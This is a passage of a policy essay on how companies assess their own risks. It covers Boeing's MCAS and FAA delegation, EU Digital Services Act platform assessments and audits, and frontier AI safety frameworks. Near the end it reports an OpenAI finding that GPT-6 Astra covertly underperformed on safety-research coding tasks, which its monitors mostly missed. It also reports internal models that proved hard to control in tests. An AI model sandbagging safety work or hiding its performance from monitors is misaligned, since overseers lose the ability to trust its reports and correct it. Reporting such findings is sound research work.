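Much of the record looks like honest error. In December 2015 an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another employee asked what would happen if the sensor's data were wrong, and a colleague replied, falsely, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The chief project engineer told the committee's staff that when he approved the stronger version he did not know that it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the ten-second result. Greed is also a poor explanation for the single sensor, because the MAX already carried two sensors and Boeing had used two on the tanker. A company that understood the danger had good reason to fix it early.

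The decision about how to describe MCAS is harder to excuse, because the staff wrote down their commercial reason for it. Boeing replies that the team's manager chose to keep the name MCAS, and that employees repeatedly told regulators it was new. Dennis Muilenburg, then its chief executive, testified that Boeing left MCAS out of the manual to avoid burdening pilots with details they didn't need. In a January 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them, the former chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

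The documents show that Boeing had the simulator result and that its staff connected MCAS with the cost of training, but not that the engineers rated the hazard as they did to protect the Southwest contract. The House Transportation Committee wrote that it was "difficult to know" whether Boeing's lack of openness was deliberate deception or poor judgement. Boeing had studied the danger of a slow reaction but not reported it, and had never properly studied the danger of the stronger system.

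### The law of 2020

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. The FAA must now approve each new authorised representative at an aircraft maker, and managers who interfere with representatives' work face fines. If a design feature's failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it can delegate the decision on compliance.

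The act also requires manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it could fail. Manufacturers must report any failure they have concluded would be hazardous or catastrophic. These duties would have covered both MCAS and the simulator result. They are less useful against dangers the manufacturer hasn't noticed. The FAA still needs engineers with the time and knowledge to look for those themselves.

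In 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the certificate that each finished MAX needs before delivery, and in 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787. In September 2025 it allowed Boeing to issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. Boeing kept its delegated authority over design throughout, and the FAA renewed that authority in 2025 for three years.

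## Online platforms in the EU: companies told to assess the risks of their own design

The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers social networks, online shops and search engines, names broad areas of risk and requires the largest companies to work out how their own services could cause harm in each. Unlike aviation rules, which limit how often a catastrophic failure may occur, the Act sets no numerical limit.

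### What the law asks for

The strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 25 of them. Five articles matter most here:

| Article | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 34 | Identify and assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
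| 35 | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 37 | Hire and pay an independent auditor every year |
| 40 | Give regulators and approved researchers access to data |
| 42 | Publish the assessment and the audit report, without confidential details |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

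Article 34 of the act, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), covers risks from a service's design as well as from how people use it. The areas include illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, the protection of minors, and users' physical and mental well-being. The company must also consider its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees next.

The company writes the scenarios used to assess its risks. Under mental well-being, it could describe a teenager who comes across a post that encourages self-harm. It could also describe a teenager who lingers on a video about dieting and gets 80 more like it that evening, none of which breaks any rule. The company needs better moderation to deal with the first scenario, but to deal with the second it has to change the software that keeps people watching, and therefore looking at adverts.

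Rules that ask AI developers to assess themselves, including the EU's own, similarly name the types of risk and leave companies to describe how harm could happen. The platforms' reports are therefore good evidence of what companies do when given this task.

### What the first reports passed over

Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first assessments in late 2024. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) examines the assessments by Google, Meta, TikTok and X, which cover six services. The group compared the published versions with the law, independent research and leaked company documents.

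It found that the companies wrote far more about harmful posts and malicious users than about design. Only Google acknowledged that one of its services, YouTube, might stimulate behavioural addiction in children. Facebook's 95-page report used the phrase "problematic use" once, as background to a safety measure. X accepted that heavy use of social media might increase the risk of depression and self-harm, but its remedy was a ban on posts that promote suicide, which does not address heavy use. TikTok listed its screen-time tools without saying that its design might be the reason people needed them.

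When companies assessed risks to elections, they likewise mostly described manipulation by outsiders. However, a leaked internal Facebook report had found that the platform's own recommendations led to 64% of joins to violent extremist groups.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, a brief on the whole first round, also concluded that most companies had not given enough attention to design. It added that they said too little about their data and methods, and that outside researchers still lacked the access to check the companies' claims.

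These reviews come close to testing whether companies favour risks that are harmless to admit. In the same reports, under the same law, companies discussed at length the risks they could reduce by removing posts, but said little about those they could reduce only by making the product less absorbing. But nobody measured whether the neglected risks were as serious as the others, and the Coordination Group consists of campaigners who want platforms to change their design. Companies may also have written mainly about moderation simply because they reused old material. Platforms had run moderation departments for years, and the group found that most of the data in the reports was already public.

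YouTube is a partial exception, since it also earns more when people watch longer. Still, naming the risk of addiction required little of Google. Its remedies were reminders to take a break or go to bed, and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts and in the children's app. Google didn't report how well they worked. The Coordination Group cites a study that the Center for Countering Digital Hate did without YouTube's help. It simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching a video about eating disorders for the first time. A third of the videos YouTube then suggested contained harmful content about eating disorders.

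KPMG judged that the companies' risk frameworks had matured by 2025, though they still had work to do on assessing new features. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three rounds of assessments, and its *Five critical lessons from three years of DSA risk assessments* still asks platforms for information to substantiate their claims.

The regulators have also relied on these reports. In November 2025 the Commission and national authorities published their first overview of the main risks on large platforms. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies “massive risks” on online platforms* describes it as a 48-page report that was based on the platforms' data and judged their management of the risks generally effective. According to Creatives Unite's *First DSA Report Points to Key Systemic Risks on Large Online Platforms* (2025), it also drew on independent research and contributions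 from civil society. A critique published in July 2026, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, urges the authorities to examine the companies' assessments more critically and use more outside studies.

### TikTok

TikTok has tested both duties in Article 34, which requires platforms to assess new features before launch and to assess the existing service properly. TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app, had a rewards programme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos. TikTok launched the programme without first assessing its risks, and later withdrew it from the EU. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) cites the withdrawal as an example of what can happen when a platform skips the assessment. The breach was easy to prove because the law required a document before launch and TikTok didn't have one. It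 is much harder for a regulator to show that an existing assessment is inadequate.

#### How the missing risk got onto the list

TikTok's main product is the "For You" feed, an endless series of videos that its recommender system selects for each user. Critics say the feed leads some people into *rabbit holes*, long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness or weight loss. Amnesty International published research on this in 2023 (Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). In its first risk assessment, from the same year, TikTok claimed that it varied what younger users saw, but the Coordination Group found that the assessment otherwise failed to address the problem.

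Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's 2025 assessment differed by naming the risk "Concentrated Content" and accepting that repeated viewing could harm people even when every video followed TikTok's rules. TikTok placed this risk in a wider category of engagement risks and gave the whole category a single set of ratings. It rated harm as likely, and the risk as medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

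Isola criticizes TikTok for giving little basis for these ratings. TikTok's main safeguard, *dispersion*, is meant to stop the feed from recommending a series of similar videos, but TikTok didn't disclose how much repetition it tolerated. To support the lower rating after safeguards, it cited its removal of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But if none of the teenager's 80 dieting videos breaks a rule, the removal figures would be the same whether or not dispersion works.

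TikTok may have had better evidence. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. The report describes a control group of about 10% of users who didn't get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies use control groups to measure a change's effects. Martin doesn't say what TikTok learned or whether the group included Europeans, so the article doesn't prove that the company left a known result out of its EU assessment.

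The gap in TikTok's assessment was different in 2025 from what it had been in 2023. TikTok now listed the risk and had a rough scenario for it, but the evidence and the estimate were still weak. A regulator who compared only lists of risks would have thought the problem was solved.

#### The Commission's findings

The European Commission has issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), from February, concerns autoplay, notifications, the recommender system and *infinite scroll*, which loads new videos for as long as the user keeps swiping. It states that TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users, and in particular that it disregarded how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it, both of which can indicate compulsive use. The Commission also found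 the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, and wants TikTok to change the basic design of the service.

TikTok called this a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Findings in July were about the privacy of minors' accounts.

In November the Commission turned to TikTok's "rabbit hole" video feeds. Martin reports that the Commission thought TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly or set up suitable safeguards. It considered dispersion ineffective and said the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what users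 say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate".

If the Commission is right about the size of the harm, this risk threatened TikTok's business, because Article 35 would have required effective measures against it, including redesigning the feed that holds people's attention. One official described the case as "addressing a business model".

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) makes nearly the same complaint about Meta as the Commission made about TikTok. It says Meta did not consider autoplay and infinite scroll and disregarded available information on minors' use at night. Similar gaps at two companies with similar products are stronger evidence of a shared incentive than gaps at one, but the same regulator made both findings and neither is final.

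To build its case on rabbit holes, the Commission analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so that any harm would have to come from repetition. An official told reporters that the tests didn't need access to the exact algorithm, although the Commission had also obtained internal documents and data. The Commission took two and a half years to build the means to investigate, a long time given that TikTok can change its product at will.

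The Commission keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, as the Federal Reserve once did with its stress test models. Outsiders therefore can't yet judge how strong the case against Meta is. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) questions the legality and function of the preliminary findings.

In mid-November 2026 the TikTok case was still at the preliminary stage, and TikTok could inspect the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision or fine. The Commission had already put part of its own scenario into a proposed law. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September, would stop platforms from relying only on signs of engagement, such as viewing time, when they recommend content to children.

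### Auditors whom the platforms pay

An auditor could have found the weaknesses in TikTok's assessment earlier. Under Article 37, auditors must have the technical expertise to examine a platform's algorithms, and the company must give them the data. The act also bans conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform. But *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) points out that the platform commissions and pays for the audit, much as Boeing paid the employees who approved designs for the FAA.

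KPMG audited TikTok in the first round and gave no opinion on whether the company had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The Commission was already investigating TikTok's compliance with those duties, and auditors argued that it might have evidence they had not seen. Albert, who reviewed all 19 first-round audits, found that auditors withheld opinions in this way for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors' industry group had recommended the practice, which removes the independent check on the platforms that regulators most suspect. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in the act that allows auditors to skip auditing a duty because a regulator is investigating it, though an auditor faces a legal risk if the Commission later contradicts its opinion.

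Holznagel read most of the first-round reports and found that auditors who gave an opinion on systemic risks mainly checked procedure. The accounting firm EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring the probability and severity of each risk, but there is no sign that it made its own estimates. EY, KPMG and Deloitte, which together carried out 17 of the 19 audits, stated that they were giving no opinion on the design or operation of algorithms.

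Auditors also used the companies' interpretations of the law. For example, the act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. The auditor, EY, had agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to offer legal interpretations, so it did not question whether 72 hours was fast enough.

The auditors did sometimes find against their clients. KPMG counted their opinions on each duty and found that 11% were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. Wikipedia was the only platform with no negative opinions in the first round. But auditors disagreed with their clients mostly on matters they could check against a clear rule. In the second round, 43% of the reports were negative on the duty to tell users promptly what the platform had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. In the first round, only X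 received any negative opinions on assessing and reducing systemic risks, partly because the law gives auditors no benchmark for a good assessment of systemic risk.

X's auditor, FTI Consulting, went ahead with the audit despite an open investigation. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. In one case, X claimed to have a separate assessment but didn't produce it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, arguing that the Commission might interpret the law differently. For the second round of audits, X hired another firm, BDO, which gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

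Of the 19 companies, only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the two rounds. X replaced the only auditor that had given a negative opinion on systemic risks. Changing auditors is legal, and regular changes can protect an auditor's independence, but any of the other companies could also replace its auditor after a negative opinion.

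## What frontier developers' safety frameworks list and leave out

The Digital Services Act gives platforms a list of risk areas to assess, but frontier AI developers had no such list when they wrote their first safety frameworks, and each company decided for itself which dangers to include. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and others followed after a 2024 summit in Seoul where companies promised to publish such policies. Laws in the EU, California and New York now build on these documents, so a risk that a company leaves out can also be missing from what its regulator reads.

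### Anthropic's policy, piece by piece

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds. The first covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that helps a well-funded team develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to sabotage an organisation that relies on them, such as Anthropic itself. The fourth covers AI that automates research, above all AI research.

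For each threshold, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. To guard against new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, which include controls against model theft and software that screens for dangerous requests. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers are unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or do catastrophic harm with a stolen model. Anthropic says it can't commit to meeting the industry recommendations on its own.

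Anthropic's policy names no specific tests or pass marks. Instead, staff write a Risk Report every three to six months, covering threat models, test results, safeguards and remaining risk. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, see the report after that decision. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

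An outside reviewer has to examine a Risk Report if the trust asks for a review, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and its public version omits important information. Anthropic picks the reviewer with the trust's approval. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The platforms' auditors also mainly checked procedure. Anthropic writes its own list of risks, scenarios, estimates and thresholds, produces most of the evidence, and sets the terms of the check.

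The reports contain reasoning that few outsiders could supply. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers didn't intend, on eight claims that a critic can challenge individually. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

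Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, or if it expects progress to do so, and automation is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, the industry normally triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, it would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

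In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that crossing the threshold requires progress to speed up compared with the past. Suppose progress would have slowed to a threefold gain a year without AI tools, and the tools keep it at ninefold. The tools have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, but the threshold isn't crossed because progress is no faster than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by what it expected from future models. This makes it unlikely that the July clarification was an attempt to avoid crossing the threshold.

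### Five companies, risk by risk

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its own policy and tracks three areas of capability. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California and EU law. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the comparison below uses the versions that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study from the research organisation SaferAI.

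| Risk area | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | Tracked, with tiers | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Tracked, with tiers | Covered |
| Loss of control | One threshold | Tiers, mostly exploratory | Exploratory levels |
| Automated AI research | One threshold | Tracked | Covered |
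| Persuasion and manipulation | No threshold | Dropped in 2025, back in 2026 without tiers | Covered |

Of the twelve companies Stelling and colleagues studied, only Google DeepMind covered all the areas they looked for. Meta was unusual in publishing concrete scenarios, such as an automated break-in at a well-defended company and fraud large enough to cause widespread economic damage. xAI set out five steps by which somebody might develop a biological or chemical weapon with AI's help, and Stelling and colleagues considered this the best risk model published in any framework.

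The companies also disagree about how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The document that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the law uses the legislature's much lower threshold and includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it sets none for loss of control.

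### SaferAI's scores

In a study first posted in December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

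Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion, to allow for the possibility that low scores only reflected an unrealistic standard for a young industry. The result was 54%, so the typical framework could have scored three times as high using only practices that already existed.

No company scored above 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. A few mentioned that testing might reveal new dangers, but none described a process for finding them. A regulator who reads such a framework learns about the dangers the company has already listed. The companies also didn't state what combination of probability and harm they would accept, so an outsider can't tell whether their safeguards meet their own standards.

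Several companies made their thresholds or safeguards depend on what their competitors did. Meta's thresholds applied only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic both allowed themselves to judge their safeguards against what others were doing. Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another company developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

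Anthropic's defence is that if a careful developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That is a serious argument about what a company should do, but it produces a poor risk model for a regulator. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models. If any one of them withdrew its model, an attacker could switch to another, so each company can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the danger. The regulator needs to estimate the danger from all five together, and adding up the companies' separate estimates would understate it.

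The study measured what companies promised rather than what they did, and a company can do less or more than it promised. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual report on its test results, which its framework had committed it to share. A draft of that framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, had dropped them. This is perhaps the most suspicious sequence in the study, although it doesn't show why xAI removed the thresholds. SaferAI also helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third, so SaferAI's scores are not wholly independent.

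Anthropic has since replaced the version that SaferAI scored. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment narrowed in February 2026. For a model past the automated-research threshold, Anthropic now commits to delay if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched. Neither commitment applies if a close competitor lacks strong safety measures, though Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

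All twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Anthropic has since improved its policy on this point and now says its outside reviewers may publish their criticisms as long as they don't disclose confidential details.

### What developers report about harms to society

Companies can also describe their risks outside safety frameworks, in the reports they publish when they release models. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 of these reports and 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. They checked each source for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

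The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders did broader and more rigorous work on bias, harmful content and unequal performance. Part of that contrast comes from the method, because Reuel and colleagues accepted only peer-reviewed papers from outsiders, and a researcher who publishes a paper on bias has examined it in some depth. This selection doesn't explain the decline in the developers' own reporting.

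Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer has authoritative information about where its training data came from, what the model cost, how much computing infrastructure it used, and who moderated the content. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed developers and found that they gave such disclosures low priority unless disclosing helped sell the product or was legally required.

The interviews suggest that a company may leave out a subject because nobody inside gains from covering it, rather than to conceal a risk. This can happen even if the findings would not harm the business. Anthropic and OpenAI have revised or added frameworks since Reuel and colleagues searched for sources between July and October 2025, but the new documents set no thresholds for any of the seven subjects. Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts deal with concerns short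 of catastrophe.

### Do the missing risks threaten the business?

Whether a risk threatens a company's business depends partly on the rules that would force the company to act on it, and in AI those rules are often in the company's own framework. A company that sets no threshold for a risk also avoids any such rule. A fairer test of whether the risk threatens the business is to ask what it could cost the company to treat the risk as it treats biological weapons, with a threshold and required safeguards.

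Critics most often suspect developers of avoiding the five risks below. The second column gives a prominent early warning, not necessarily the first.

| Risk | Early warning | Coverage in frameworks | Has coverage shrunk? | Possible cost of a strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | Computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, 1976 | No threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI | No, there was none | Less engaging chatbots |
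| Persuasion | OpenAI's first framework, 2023 | Google DeepMind; OpenAI, without tiers | Yes, at OpenAI in 2025, then partly restored | Delayed releases, fewer uses in politics and marketing |
| Automated AI research | Mathematician I. J. Good, 1965 | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Still listed, but Anthropic promises less | Slower development of new models |
| Job loss | Mathematician Norbert Wiener, 1950 | No threshold at Anthropic or OpenAI | No, there was none | Fewer sales of AI that does whole jobs |
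| Concentration of power | OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Anthropic, in part | No clear change | Limits on the company's use of its own models |

Admitting any of the five risks in the table could hurt the companies, and only one has a firm place in their frameworks, which at first sight supports the critics. The companies' innocent explanation is that these documents are about catastrophes. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI will track a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible.

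Job loss would normally fail the last test because it builds up over years and governments can respond. Emotional reliance may fail it too. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and seriously worsens the mental health of one in 10,000. It would harm 50,000 people, but no single incident would harm 50. Thresholds designed for explosions and epidemics will miss this kind of harm even if the company is honest.

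That explanation would be more convincing if the companies had shown how they applied their tests. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta both published criteria for including risks but did not explain why the excluded risks failed to meet them. The companies also set these criteria themselves, so a regulator who adopts a developer's definition of catastrophe also adopts most of that developer's list of risks.

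Persuasion is the hardest case for the companies. In 2023, OpenAI considered it severe enough to track. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the tracked categories and said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk elsewhere. A year later, OpenAI brought the risk back as manipulation in its governance framework, because the EU's code of practice requires companies to assess it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets no tiers for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

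That argument has some merit, because a propaganda campaign depends on who runs the accounts and who reads the posts, which a laboratory test of the model can't reveal. But a risk without a tier can't easily delay a release. OpenAI's definition gives influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as examples, all of them the work of malicious customers. It doesn't include a chatbot that persuades its own users to keep talking to it. Social media companies made the same distinction, writing at length about harmful posts but little about their feeds.

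Automated AI research is the best counterexample to the critics' claim. Developers want AI to speed up their research, and a strict limit on this would interfere with their plans more than almost anything else in a framework. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include automated AI research in their frameworks. Anthropic has weakened the requirements that apply once it crosses its threshold, but a company that hid inconvenient risks would not have written the threshold at all.

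The frameworks also give little coverage to some risks that developers could acknowledge without losing much revenue. Anthropic's weapons thresholds don't include nuclear weapons. OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Refusing to help with uranium enrichment would lose a developer few paying customers, so lost revenue is a poor explanation for this gap.

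Concentration of power gets mixed treatment. Anthropic's policy mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power as a reason to watch automated research. It also recommends that the industry as a whole control what employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with powerful models. Anthropic's own plan is to log its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by insiders.

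Critics chose these five risks because they already suspected companies of leaving them out, so the table can't show how often companies omit risks that threaten their own interests. It does count against the simple claim that companies leave out all such risks. The table better fits a narrower pattern. Frameworks cover criminals who misuse a model and models that disobey their developers, but include little about harm from a product that does what a paying customer wants. Emotional reliance and much of the expected job loss are harms of that kind. A regulator who wants risk models for these harms will probably have to request them specifically.

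### Bad news from the developers themselves

Companies sometimes publish findings that hurt them. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra*.

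OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold. It acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered all the training runs in which models used tools, and estimated that the new monitoring would take about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. OpenAI disclosed this risk before release, even though by any reasonable reading it threatened the company's business.

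Two facts make the example less reassuring. OpenAI had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so outsiders already had reason to ask questions. The framework also had not prepared OpenAI for the result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had pointed out that OpenAI had yet to specify what it would do at the Critical level. Sixteen months after that version appeared, OpenAI was working out its response with a model already in training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is now revising the framework.

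*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which OpenAI published in November, reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI presented them as safety research. It completed about 10% of the graded items, compared with about 16% on matched tasks presented as research into AI capabilities. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI could not fully establish why.

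A regulator would have struggled to discover this alone, because the experiment needed versions of the model from different points in training. That is a good reason to get evidence from developers. The disclosure is weaker evidence that developers will admit to risks that threaten their business, since no rule obliged OpenAI to withdraw or delay anything as a result. The finding also suggests a problem with developers' evidence in general. If AI systems do a growing share of safety research and sometimes do it badly without flagging the problem, a company can pass on a poor risk assessment in good faith.

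The companies don't publish everything they find. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

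Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would hardly make such a decision in under a week, so the timing doesn't show that the article caused it. But outsiders who relied on official announcements learned of the problem later than Axios readers did. Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and its staff may have had doubts for some time before then.

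### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic also had to describe its risks to prospective investors in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

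In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The filing also covers cyberattacks and dangerous misinformation, neither of which has a threshold in the company's safety policy. Ortutay quotes another warning from it, that the models could develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place.

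The prospectus lists more risks largely because investors can sue a company for leaving out an important one, while adding another places almost no burden on the company, since it doesn't require a pause or safeguard. A regulator could use such a filing to check whether a framework's list is complete. The filing would be of little use for scenarios or estimates, because a warning that something might harm the business doesn't explain how it would happen or how likely it is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little information for the rest of the public about the risks they face.

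It did produce one important disclosure. Anthropic stated in an early amendment that it "may imminently meet" its automated-research threshold, and in the amendment of 10 November that it had done so. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety report accompanying the release of that new model, is dated one day earlier. It concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A regulator who read only the system card would have missed the more important statement.

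## The European Union: a fixed list of AI risks and risk models bought by the regulator

A developer can drop a risk from its own safety framework at any time, but if it signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it has to assess four specified risks whether or not it agrees with the list. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules, is also paying outside researchers to build risk models that it can compare with the developers' own.

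### Who does what under the Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks specific to the abilities of the most advanced models. Thirteen appointed experts wrote a code that sets out the details. They included Marta Ziosi and Anka Reuel, who have both published critical studies of how developers manage and report risks. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent developer that hadn't signed.

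In its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess the same four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of the public or of important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must draw on the Code's examples, which include public mental health, economic security and concentration of power. Together, the fixed risks and the examples touch on all five risks that critics suspect developers of avoiding: emotional reliance, persuasion, automated AI research, job loss and concentration of power.

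A developer can still exclude one of the examples by concluding that it isn't systemic. For instance, it could argue that the risk of lonely people becoming dependent on its chatbot isn't specific to the most advanced models, because a model two generations old could have the same effect. But the developer has to describe to the AI Office how it looked for risks, which gives the Office a chance to question the exclusion. European pesticide regulators had no such chance when companies decided that a study wasn't worth submitting.

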